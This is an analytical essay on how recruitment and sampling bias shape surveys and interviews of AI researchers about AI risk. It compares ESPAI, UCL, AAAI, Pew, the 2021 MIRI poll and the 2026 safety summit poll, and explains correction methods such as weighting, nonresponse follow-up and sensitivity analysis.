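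Field and colleagues acknowledge that the sample wasn't random and make no definitive claim about a consensus. Reporting the figure separately for each channel would have made it easier to interpret. If everyone from the MATS network had named automated research but only half of the workshop participants had, readers would have good reason to suspect that recruitment had skewed the figure. Similar results in all three channels would be mildly reassuring.

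Counts of what people said in open conversation are also less exact than they look. The first author alone developed the categories, and a language model, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly for themselves. In the main text, half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected this, and six more gave nuanced answers. The abstract also lists power concentration among participants' most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six interviews, while 17 people feared that society would adapt too slowly.

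Retelling can make such results sound more general. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a post for a policy audience, Field (2026) correctly gives the figure as 20 of 25 interviewees. But he opens by writing that researchers at top AI companies are worried about automating "one job above all others: their own". Only seven of the interviewees worked at those companies at the time. According to the paper, almost all participants favoured measures for greater transparency, but Field writes that they "universally agreed" on visibility as a priority.

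The interviews are much better evidence about participants' reasons. Eighteen participants explained that automated research would amplify other dangers, including ones unrelated to an AI escaping control, by speeding up everything else. A multiple-choice survey could easily miss that argument if its designers hadn't thought of it.

They also show that one person can hold views that seem contradictory when reported as percentages. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts contain some scepticism about explosive growth, so at least 11 of the 20 people who named automated research as a severe risk also expressed such doubts. One researcher at a frontier company expected the change to be gradual and visible. "20 of 25" therefore does not mean that most of these researchers confidently expected a runaway process.

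Participants gave several explanations for why lab researchers took the idea more seriously than academics did. People at the labs said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it and that they had seen earlier predictions of slow progress fail. One participant said academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers leave universities to join the labs, and that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. These explanations could all be partly true. A larger survey could test some of them, for instance by asking lab staff what they believed before they were hired.

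The size of the divide is less certain than its existence. With seven lab researchers and nine academics, one or two different participants could change the comparison noticeably. If most of the lab researchers were recruited through MATS and most of the academics through workshops, ties to AI safety could also explain some of the difference.

Participants generally reported that their colleagues and organisations shared their views. If they were right, opinion clusters by workplace, which is what made the first wave in the lab example so unrepresentative. But they may have overestimated the agreement, because people often discuss their views with colleagues who share them.

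### A conference and the team's own contacts

When a team recruits through its own professional network, the team is in effect the seed. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, recruited partly this way for a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 17 of whom they also interviewed. They wanted to know how much these researchers value studies with human participants, such as interviews and behavioural experiments, and what prevents them from doing more.

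The team recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI (IASEAI). They contacted attendees who had published at least one paper, held a senior position or otherwise met a minimum level of research engagement. They also posted an open call on their own social media and searched for researchers who had written influential papers, especially in fields with too few respondents. Participants received no payment.

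Recruiting at the IASEAI conference had one clear advantage over a referral chain, because both safety and ethics researchers attend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped which safety and ethics researchers write papers together, and Bo and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two communities have developed largely in parallel. A chain that began among safety researchers might therefore need many waves to reach the ethicists.

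The sample was still narrow in other ways. About 71% of respondents worked in academia, and 91% in North America or Europe. Only seven people (7.5%) came from industry, and Bo and colleagues describe this as too few given the industry's influence. One different answer would change a percentage for that group by 14 points. Respondents rated human extinction as one of the more serious of four AI risks, but people who attend a conference on safe and ethical AI have already shown that they take such risks seriously.

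Homophily may also have affected answers about the survey's main subject, research with human participants. All six members of the team have done such research, so their contacts probably view it more favourably than most AI researchers do. Interviewees were even more likely to favour it, because they had volunteered for a second conversation. Ten of the 17 had direct or related experience of it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics of these methods may be underrepresented.

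Technical researchers' preference for studies with people was about 0.3 points weaker, on a five-point scale, than that of social scientists and others in the "sociotechnical" group. Bo and colleagues believe the real difference is larger, because the sceptics they missed would have widened it.

That is plausible if most of the missing sceptics are technical researchers. Those who attend a conference that mixes disciplines are probably more open to other methods than those who stay away, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. But if the survey missed sceptics equally in every discipline, it would overstate average enthusiasm while the difference between disciplines stayed about the same. Bo and colleagues have no data on the people who didn't respond, so they can't tell which happened.

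## How the answers change with who is asked

Bo and colleagues could not tell how much recruiting through a conference and their own contacts had shaped their results. Comparing surveys that recruited in different ways can show how much recruitment matters, but the questions and dates usually differ too. When the median estimate of the chance of a disaster is 5% in one survey and 25% in another, the difference may come from who was asked, what they were asked, or when.

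### The samples side by side

The table compares the best-known surveys with four smaller ones. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people to find out why their estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, differ widely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks. In 2021, a MIRI employee polled people who worked on long-term AI risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, polled attendees.

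| Survey and date | Sampling frame | Respondents (and number invited, where known) | Industry share, where known | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two sets of conference attendees, a Greek AI association, 100 highly cited authors | 170 of 549 | – | Long-run effect of human-level AI, split among five outcomes | Mean of 18% for existential catastrophe |
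| MIRI employee's poll, 2021 | Staff of AI safety organisations and some AI labs | 44 of about 117 | – | Chance that the future will be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | Median of 30% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 of 20,066 | Lower than among the authors invited | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similar | Median of 5% |
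| UCL, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 of 99,516 | 23%, including the public sector | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| AAAI, published 2025 | Members of the association | 475 | 19% | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said it was unlikely |
| Pew, published 2025 | Authors and presenters at AI conferences, living in the US | 1,013 | – | AI's effect on the US over 20 years | 56% expected a positive effect |
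| Bao and colleagues, published 2025 | Corresponding authors in Web of Science | 2,352 of about 29,000 | – | AI's risks and benefits | 41% saw both as high |
| Field, published 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus students, contacts and safety researchers | 111 of 1,090 | 16% | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Specialists in AI risks | 272 | – | Chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean of 21.5% |
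| Safety summit, 2026 | People attending the summit | 59 | – | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25% |

The number invited by Bao and colleagues is a calculation from their response rate of 8%.

The last column mixes shares of people, medians and means, so its results can't be ranked from least to most alarmed. UCL's 3% and ESPAI's 5%, two of the figures people most often compare, measure different things.

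### The UCL survey, and why 3% and 5% don't conflict

O'Donovan and colleagues ran the UCL survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They sent an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment. Their 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4% by counting only the responses that the UCL team analysed, and contrasts it with ESPAI's 15%.

That comparison is a little unfair to UCL. The 4% excludes 1,058 people who finished the questionnaire, apparently because they had not clicked "yes" on the consent form, while ESPAI's 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question. If both teams counted everyone who opened the survey, ESPAI's rate would be about 18% and UCL's 7.6%. If both counted only people who finished, the rates would be about 14% and 5%. On either measure, ESPAI's rate was between two and three times UCL's, rather than nearly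 four times. Some of the remaining gap may come from dead email addresses, which the ESPAI team removed from its calculation.

The 3% comes from the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Malicious use was the largest, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people.

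The rank of existential risk depends partly on how O'Donovan and colleagues drew the categories. They put answers about "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) into separate categories. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. The team did combine four categories about how people use AI, and reported that these made up nearly 25% of answers. Comparing that 25% with the 3% for existential risk means comparing a group of categories with a single one. Still, not every answer about control or safety concerned extinction, and even 12% would leave a large majority whose main worry was something else.

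ESPAI respondents estimated a probability, and the median was 5%. This doesn't conflict with the UCL result, because UCL asked respondents for their one main worry. If 100 researchers all thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and was almost certain to flood the internet with false information, all 100 might name false information as their main worry. The UCL method would then give 0% for existential risk, and the ESPAI method would give a median of 5%. If instead three researchers were sure of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, the UCL method would give 3% and the ESPAI method a median of zero.

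The 3% can't show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely, because someone with two serious worries could name only one of them. Nor can the 5% show that extinction is what they worry about most. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, goes further than the question allows in her blog post *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But she adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

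Another UCL question is better evidence that researchers are fairly relaxed. Some 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Even this doesn't conflict with ESPAI's median, since a person can see a small chance of disaster and still expect the benefits to outweigh the risks.

### Are particular labs over-represented?

The large surveys report the sector people work in, not their employer. Readers therefore can't tell whether a sample has too many people from OpenAI or too few from Anthropic.

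Academics dominate all three samples. Industry made up 16% of Field's respondents and 19% of AAAI's. UCL's figure was 23%, but it also includes the public sector. The teams used different lists and got similar shares, but this doesn't show that the shares are accurate, because all three lists favour people who publish or belong to an academic association.

The shortage of industry researchers may not matter much, because the UCL data suggest that their views are mostly close to those of academics. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. Researchers in companies were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4% in universities) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9%, against 7%). They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If half of all AI researchers worked in companies,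 reweighting the sample to match would raise the overall figure for hype by less than a percentage point.

Field found signs of a larger difference. He asked when people should build AGI, and 36% of industry respondents said they should build it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. But the industry percentages are consistent with a group of only 14 people, so the 36% probably represents five of them.

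Neither survey can show what frontier-lab staff think, because most people in "industry" work elsewhere and may hold different views. Company researchers in general seem a little less worried than academics, but several participants in the interviews on automated AI research thought lab researchers took an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. If both are true, adding more company researchers to a survey could make it less representative of lab staff.

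A sampling frame can also exclude part of a lab. The Pew Research Center drew its 1,013 experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences and included only people living in the United States, so staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London could not take part.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, recruits its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from several fields, with enough people from each for readers to compare the groups. But the institute decides how large each group is, so the combined figure for "experts" depends on its choices as well as on what the experts think.

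A single organisation changed a result most clearly in the 2021 poll of people working on AI risk. Of the 27 respondents who gave an affiliation, five worked at MIRI, whose staff made up about 15% of the people invited. These five put the chance of a drastically worse future from misaligned AI at 80% on average, while respondents from OpenAI gave about 21%. The average for all 44 respondents was 40%, and would have been about 35% without the five from MIRI. The poll also went to DeepMind, but no respondent gave it as their affiliation.

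Another team surveyed many of the same organisations that year, and only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI. Respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was 23%, and the median was 10%. Part of the gap between the two polls must come from the mix of organisations, but the mix can't explain all of it, because the first poll's median was still 26% after excluding respondents who worked at MIRI or gave no affiliation.

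The form of the question may explain some of the remaining difference between the two surveys. People typed in a number in the first survey but chose from a list in the second. The list had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers seem more normal. The second survey also reached more small organisations and more people who worked mainly on other subjects.

### Are enthusiasts over-represented?

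The choice of respondents almost certainly affected the answers in the earliest surveys. In 2009, Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI, at a time when few AI researchers were trying to build machines with human-level intelligence. People who thought the goal was hopeless had little reason to attend, and most of the 21 expected such machines within decades.

Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, so their results show how much the choice of group mattered. The dates in the table are medians, and the last two columns are means.

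| Group | Replied | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Extremely good outcome | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 28% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 31% | 6% |
| 100 highly cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 20% | 8% |
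| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 24% | 18% |

People at the AGI conferences expected human-level AI ten years sooner than the highly cited authors did. They made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered, because 65% of them replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association. The median for the whole sample was 2040, the same as theirs, so the claim that "experts say 2040" largely reflects the answers of people who had gone to a conference about AGI.

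These enthusiasts gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the highly cited authors did, and they also gave an extremely good outcome a higher probability. A sample with too many enthusiasts can therefore overstate how worried AI researchers are.

People who expect AGI soon don't dominate recent surveys in the same way. In the AAAI survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Among Field's respondents, only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce it, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The two teams recruited differently and defined AGI differently, so their similar results are some evidence that neither sample was made up mostly of people who expect AGI soon. Both surveys predate the progress of the last two years.

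It is harder to say whether the samples overrepresent people who think AI is good for the world. Pew found that 56% of its experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Bao and colleagues sorted people by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results, 21% of scientists were positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public, and 10% were sceptical, compared with 25% of the public.

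People who dislike a technology seldom build a career on it, so a gap between researchers and the public is not evidence of bias. In the UCL survey, only 9% of respondents thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. If the true share among researchers were 20%, those who did not hold this view must have been about 2.5 times as likely to respond as those who did. That is a large difference, but it is possible in a survey that 95% of invited people did not finish.

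### Are worried researchers over-represented?

Some polls deliberately survey safety specialists. In one, 59 people at the 2026 summit gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The lowest published answer was 5%, whereas 42% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey of AI authors gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance.

This sample includes only people whom the organisers invited and who then attended, answered the survey and agreed to have their answers published. The organisers acknowledge that it probably over-represents people who had already concluded that the risks deserve their attention.

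The event could have affected some of the answers. The organisers asked attendees to read essays beforehand, and some of the most popular essays argued for more work on the danger that a group of people might use AI to seize power. In the survey, 73% wanted more resources for this problem. The organisers think many people answered before reading much of the material, but they don't have full data on this.

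Despite these problems, the poll is a reasonable guide to what a particular set of safety leaders thought in early 2026, including how much they disagreed, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. It would be a mistake to cite the 25% as the view of AI experts in general.

People like these are too few to inflate the results of a broader survey the size of ESPAI by much. Adding all 59 to its 2,778 respondents in 2023 would have raised the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to 58.7%.

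They could matter more in a survey as small as Field's. He emailed NeurIPS authors, about 100 doctoral students and some 20 contacts on LinkedIn, and also recruited safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge that he was attending. Safety researchers made up 9% of his respondents. The statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" divided the groups sharply. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the averages were:

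- **Safety researchers:** 1.57
- **Academics:** 3.27
- **Industry:** 3.57

The averages for safety researchers in Field's results are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. Leaving those seven out would noticeably raise the overall average, from 3.13 to about 3.3, but the field would still look divided.

Most of the other respondents knew little about the theory behind AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term describes how AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. A survey that attracted mainly people from the safety community would not have produced that result.

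Worried researchers who don't work on AI safety are harder to identify, because their job titles don't distinguish them. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond and sceptics less likely. He suggests that reporting academics, industry and safety researchers separately may reduce the problem. Separate reporting does keep safety researchers from affecting the other groups' figures, but if worried academics responded more often than unworried ones, the figure for academics would still be too high.

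Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey, which came after a passage about AI that most of them would have recognised as an argument for taking its risks seriously. Those who found the passage annoying could quit at that point, although some people probably just ran out of time.

### A 21.5% chance of catastrophe

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe within five years. The figure comes from a survey that Saeri and colleagues carried out in September 2025.

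One study sampled experts on AI's harms rather than AI researchers specifically. People counted as experts if they knew a great deal about those harms, had dealt with them professionally or had contributed to research on them, so the panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as technical researchers. The team recruited through four channels, one of which was direct emails to people in an expert database. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America.

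After joining, participants selected themselves a second time by choosing the risks they knew about and estimating the severity of only those. The number of people rating each risk therefore ranged from 34 to 163. Someone who has spent years studying AI-enabled cyberattacks may be the best-informed person to rate them, but probably chose the subject because it seemed dangerous. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually concerned, and that their concern may be highest in their own speciality.

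Everyone on the panel, whatever their speciality, also chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, which allows a partial comparison with the specialists' severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but twentieth for severity. On this risk, the specialists were less alarmed than the full panel. However, the two questions were different, and a risk can be a common concern without being likely to kill a million people.

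The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer several times and can revise their answers after seeing what others wrote. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but the final answers are not independent of one another. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. Many are also listed as authors. If they knew in advance that they would be, the credit may have attracted people who wanted to be associated with a paper on AI's dangers.

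The definition of a catastrophe was much broader than ESPAI's. It covered more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, so a financial disaster in which nobody died would count. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

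The 21.5% is the average probability that participants gave for one of the 24 risks, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming that companies and governments take no additional steps to reduce it. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) correctly describes the figure as a probability in the article, but its full headline includes "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The same confusion between a probability and a share of people makes UCL's 3% and ESPAI's 5% look like conflicting answers.

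A mean can also be far from what most people answered. If seven out of ten participants had said 5% and three had said 60%, the mean would be 21.5%, but the median would be 5%, the same as in ESPAI.

### Separating the sample from the wording and the date

The best evidence on wording comes from surveys that put different questions to similar people at the same time. ESPAI does this by assigning versions of a question at random. In 2023, respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or similar, and 10% that "human inability to control" AI would do so. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference comes from the wording, or possibly from chance and people's habit of giving round numbers.

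Wording affects date forecasts even more. ESPAI respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every job by 2116, although the two questions sound almost the same.

The format of an answer can matter too. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those from people who answered in the usual way. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that nobody else seems to have found such an effect, and that ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than the rest. Her points are reasonable, but the experiment is still a reason not to treat 5% as a precise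 measurement of anyone's belief.

People can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both, so quoting either figure alone could give a false impression of respondents' views.

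A team can isolate the effect of the survey date only by repeating the same question with a similar sample. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same, but the forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

Publication delays make it easy to overlook when a survey was taken. The UCL team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, released a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the following March, and published its analysis of researchers' worries a year later. The 3% figure was therefore almost two years old when the 2026 paper appeared.

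The effect of the sample is clearest when different groups answer the same question at the same time. Müller and Bostrom's four groups gave average probabilities of existential catastrophe from 6% to 24%. In the 2021 poll, OpenAI staff averaged about 21% and MIRI staff about 80%. These gaps are large, although some of the groups were tiny.

This helps explain the difference between ESPAI's 5% and the summit's 25%. The summit question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, while the ESPAI question was only about AI, so wording probably accounts for a few points. The surveys were also more than two years apart. But the median answers from people in the same community were already 10% to 30% in 2021, when ESPAI's figure was no higher than it is now. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from who was asked.

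The median forecast for advanced AI was 2033 at the summit and 2047 in ESPAI. The summit asked about AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, which is an easier standard than ESPAI's requirement of every task, and its attendees had seen two more years of rapid progress. The ESPAI forecast had moved by 13 years in a single year, so a 14-year gap could arise even if the two groups would have given the same answer to the same question on the same day.

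## What can be corrected, and what cannot

Comparing surveys can suggest that recruitment changed the answers, but it doesn't show a team how to correct its own result. A team can correct some errors by calculation and others by collecting more data, especially from people who ignored the invitation. Readers can work out how large the remaining errors would have to be to overturn a finding.

### Weighting to known traits

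In weighting, a team counts respondents from underrepresented groups more heavily so that the sample matches the sampling frame on traits such as venue, sector, country or seniority. Each respondent's weight is the number of people in their group in the sampling frame divided by the number of those people who responded.

Suppose a list has 7,000 university researchers, half of them worried about an AI catastrophe, and 3,000 company researchers, a fifth of them worried. The true share is 41%. If 20% of the university researchers and 10% of the company researchers respond, regardless of their opinions, the survey gets 1,400 and 300 responses, and 45% of the respondents are worried. Weighting each university respondent by 5 and each company respondent by 10 lowers the estimate to the true 41%.

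Now suppose that 40% are worried in both sectors, and that worried researchers are 1.5 times as likely to respond as their colleagues.

| Sector | Worried researchers who respond | Others who respond | Worried share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 420 of 2,800 | 420 of 4,200 | 50% |
| Companies | 90 of 1,200 | 90 of 1,800 | 50% |

The estimate is 50% whatever weights the team gives the two sectors, so weighting doesn't reduce the ten-point error. Dividing the sample further by country and seniority wouldn't help either if worried researchers were still 1.5 times as likely to respond in every group.

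The ESPAI team's checks on venue and demographics suggest that weighting would change the 2023 results only slightly. Readers can try other weights, because Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised data.

Weighting also requires group totals. A team can count the people on its list by venue, but it has to look up each person's seniority, and nobody has totals for the whole profession. Weighted results are also less reliable when few people in a group respond. If five respondents represent 500 lab researchers, each has a weight of 100, and one different answer moves the lab figure by 20 percentage points.

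### Following up the people who did not answer

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed correcting for nonresponse in mail surveys by interviewing, in person, a random sample of the people who had not replied. A team surveying AI researchers could telephone the sampled nonrespondents, cut the questionnaire to two questions or offer a much larger payment.

Suppose a team invites 20,000 researchers. Of these, 15% respond, and 40% of the respondents are worried. The team then picks 400 of the 17,000 nonrespondents at random, gets an answer from every one and finds that 25% are worried. The estimate combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

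(0.15 × 40%) + (0.85 × 25%) = 27%

Each of the 400 represents about 42 nonrespondents, so the margin of error is nearly 4 points. That is wider than the conventional margin for the 3,000 original respondents, but their figure of 40% was 13 points too high.

The method works less well when some people in the follow-up don't answer either. If 80% of them answer and the team assumes nothing about the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 40%, before allowing for chance. If half answer, the range is 17% to 59%, which is still much narrower than the 6% to 91% from the first round alone.

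The ESPAI team drew a random sample of nonrespondents, but only to look up their public details. Asking those people one question about extremely bad outcomes would have tested the headline result far more directly, provided that most of them answered. But some might have answered carelessly just to stop the requests, and a team also has to decide how hard it is acceptable to press people who haven't responded.

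### Paying some people more

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace suggests measuring nonresponse bias by paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the team assigns the offers at random, the groups offered each amount should hold much the same mix of opinions. If the answers then differed by more than chance would produce, it would mean that the larger payment had attracted people with different opinions, unless the money itself changed how people answered.

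Suppose 15% of invited researchers respond when offered $50, and 40% of those respondents are worried about AI risk. When offered $200, 30% respond, and 34% of them are worried. Out of every 100 people invited, 6 worried researchers respond to the lower offer and 10.2 to the higher one. The extra 15 respondents therefore include 4.2 worried ones, or 28%. If the 70 people who still don't answer resemble those extra respondents, about 30% of all those invited are worried.

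This calculation assumes that anyone who would respond for $50 would also respond for $200. The last step requires the stronger assumption that people who can't be persuaded by money have similar views to those who can. An extra $150 is unlikely to sway a researcher who objects to the survey or whose employer forbids participation, and it probably means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid lab engineer.

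The test is also expensive. A team would need to send about 5,100 invitations at each price and pay out about $345,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point difference in this example. ESPAI's 2023 trial compared a $50 payment with no payment, using about 1,000 addresses for each. That was enough to compare response rates, but the trial could have detected only a large difference in opinion.

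A commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering each $100. The commenter put the payments for the 2023 survey at $138,000, while Grace has mentioned about $100,000. If 30% of the 4,000 responded, the smaller survey would have 1,200 respondents and the payments would total $120,000. Each of ESPAI's task forecasts would rest on about 110 estimates, down from 250. Doubling the response rate would justify that reduction if the main interest were the risk of extinction.

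But $100 might not double the response rate. One of the organisers replied that the team had once tried that amount and that it had, if anything, lowered the rate. The commenter suspected that the drop was due to chance. Even if the larger payment did raise the response rate, offering everyone $100 would probably reduce the bias without measuring it. To measure it, the team would have to offer a random part of the sample a different amount.

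### Comparing early and late respondents

As an easier check for nonresponse bias, many survey teams compare people who answered the first email with people who answered only after reminders. The late respondents would have been nonrespondents if the team had stopped sooner, so they may resemble the people who never answered.

Suppose 17% respond, half of them before any reminder, much as in the 2022 ESPAI. Of the early respondents, 44% are worried, compared with 36% of the late ones, for 40% overall. If the 83% who never answered are like the late respondents, the true share is 37%. If only a quarter of the nonrespondents are worried, it is 28%. The team would see the same early and late answers in both cases.

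The assumption that late respondents resemble non-respondents is weak, because people may reply late for different reasons than they refuse. Someone who answers the third reminder may have been travelling, while someone who deletes all of them may think the whole project is alarmist. In the 2023 ESPAI, the last reminder went out only eight days after the main invitation, so the "late" respondents weren't very late. A clear difference between early and late answers suggests bias, but similar answers are only weak evidence against it.

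### Combining several lists

None of these methods reaches people who were never on the list. A **multiple-frame design** draws on several lists, such as conference authors and frontier lab staff, and records who is on more than one.

Suppose a team invites a random 10% of the authors and, separately, a random 50% of the lab staff. Someone on both lists has a 55% chance of receiving an invitation, which is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5). Each person's weight is one divided by their chance of an invitation, so it is 10 for someone only on the author list, 2 for someone only on the lab list and about 1.8 for someone on both. The team can find the overlap by matching names before it sends anything, so that nobody receives two questionnaires or is counted twice.

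Getting the staff list is the hard part. Companies have one, but a company that shares it or forwards the invitations is taking part in recruitment, and its employees may wonder who will see their answers. A survey team could build its own list from papers and professional networking sites, but that list would miss people with little public presence.

Referrals can help show how incomplete such a list is. If participants refer 100 lab researchers and only 40 of them are on the team's list, the list covers roughly 40% of the staff. The true coverage is probably lower, because people with many professional contacts are more likely to be both listed and referred. The team should report the answers of referred participants separately, since even respondent-driven weights can't reliably reflect their chance of selection.

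Recruiting through several open channels doesn't have the same benefits. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026) drew its final sample of 48 people from emails to students at one university and posts on two blogging platforms and in programming communities on Reddit, Discord and Slack. No list showed how many of these channels each respondent might have seen.

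### Verified but anonymous answers from lab staff

Many lab employees will answer frankly only if their employer can't find out what they said. Petition organisers have already dealt with part of this problem. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes a letter against the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. When the article appeared, the letter had more than 450 signatures, all from verified current employees, and about half of the signers had withheld their names from the public. More than 200 people therefore trusted the organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, to keep their names from their employers.

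A survey team would be asking employees for more trust, because a questionnaire reveals more than a signature does. A cryptographic method called a blind signature removes much of the risk that the organisation verifying identities could match its records to the answers. The employee's computer creates a random code and disguises it. The verifier checks who the employee is and signs the disguised code. The computer then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a code the verifier has never seen.

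Employees could still be identified. A company may have only one employee with a certain job title, degree and length of service, so the team should ask for broad categories and publish no results for very small groups. A verification message sent to a work address leaves a record on the employer's server, and an answer that arrives a minute after the verifier signs a code is easy to match to the employee.

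Anonymity also makes some other corrections harder. Researchers can't draw a sample of nonrespondents if they don't know who has responded. Verifying employment keeps out impostors, but the verified employees may still be unusually worried or loyal to their company.

### A sensitivity analysis for any published result

Even when a team has made none of these corrections, readers can ask how unequal participation would have to be to overturn a result. For a claim about a majority, the break-even selection ratio is the share of respondents who hold the view divided by the share who don't. If people with that view were more than that many times as likely to respond as everyone else, they are not a majority of the population.

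The table applies this to five results. The UCL results come from Tech Brew and the ESPAI results from Grace and colleagues, who also quote the NLP Community Metasurvey. The last column shows the range of possible true shares if either side was up to 1.5 times as likely to respond as the other.

| Result | Share | Break-even ratio | Range at a ratio of up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more benefits than risks (UCL, 2024) | 54% | 1.2 | 44% to 64% |
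| Disagree that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war (NLP, 2022) | 64% | 1.8 | 54% to 73% |
| Good outcomes from human-level AI are likelier than bad ones (ESPAI, 2023) | 68% | 2.1 | 59% to 76% |
| AI safety research should have higher priority (ESPAI, 2023) | 70% | 2.3 | 61% to 78% |
| Did not say that AI's risks exceed its benefits (UCL, 2024) | 91% | 10 | 87% to 94% |

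Two results from the same UCL question differ greatly in how well they withstand sampling bias. A majority of respondents saw more benefits than risks, but a slight excess of optimists among them could account for that. The people who saw more risks were a minority of respondents, and they could be a majority of the field only if they were about a tenth as likely to respond as everyone else.

The reader still has to judge which ratios are plausible. In the online discussion of ESPAI, Paul Christiano argued that a ratio of 3, or even 2, would be surprising for a survey presented as being about AI progress. He started from about 1.5 because the largest differences in response between demographic groups were around that size. At that ratio, a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. This is a sensible default for an emailed survey with a vague invitation, although response rates could differ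 more by opinion than by demographic group. For an open call that mentions extinction, a reader should also try ratios of 3 or 4.

The same method works for trends. The share of ESPAI respondents who wanted AI safety research to have higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. If opinion had not changed, the selection ratio would have had to become 2.4 times as large between the two surveys. That seems unlikely because recruitment was so similar, and much of the rise probably reflects a real change in opinion.

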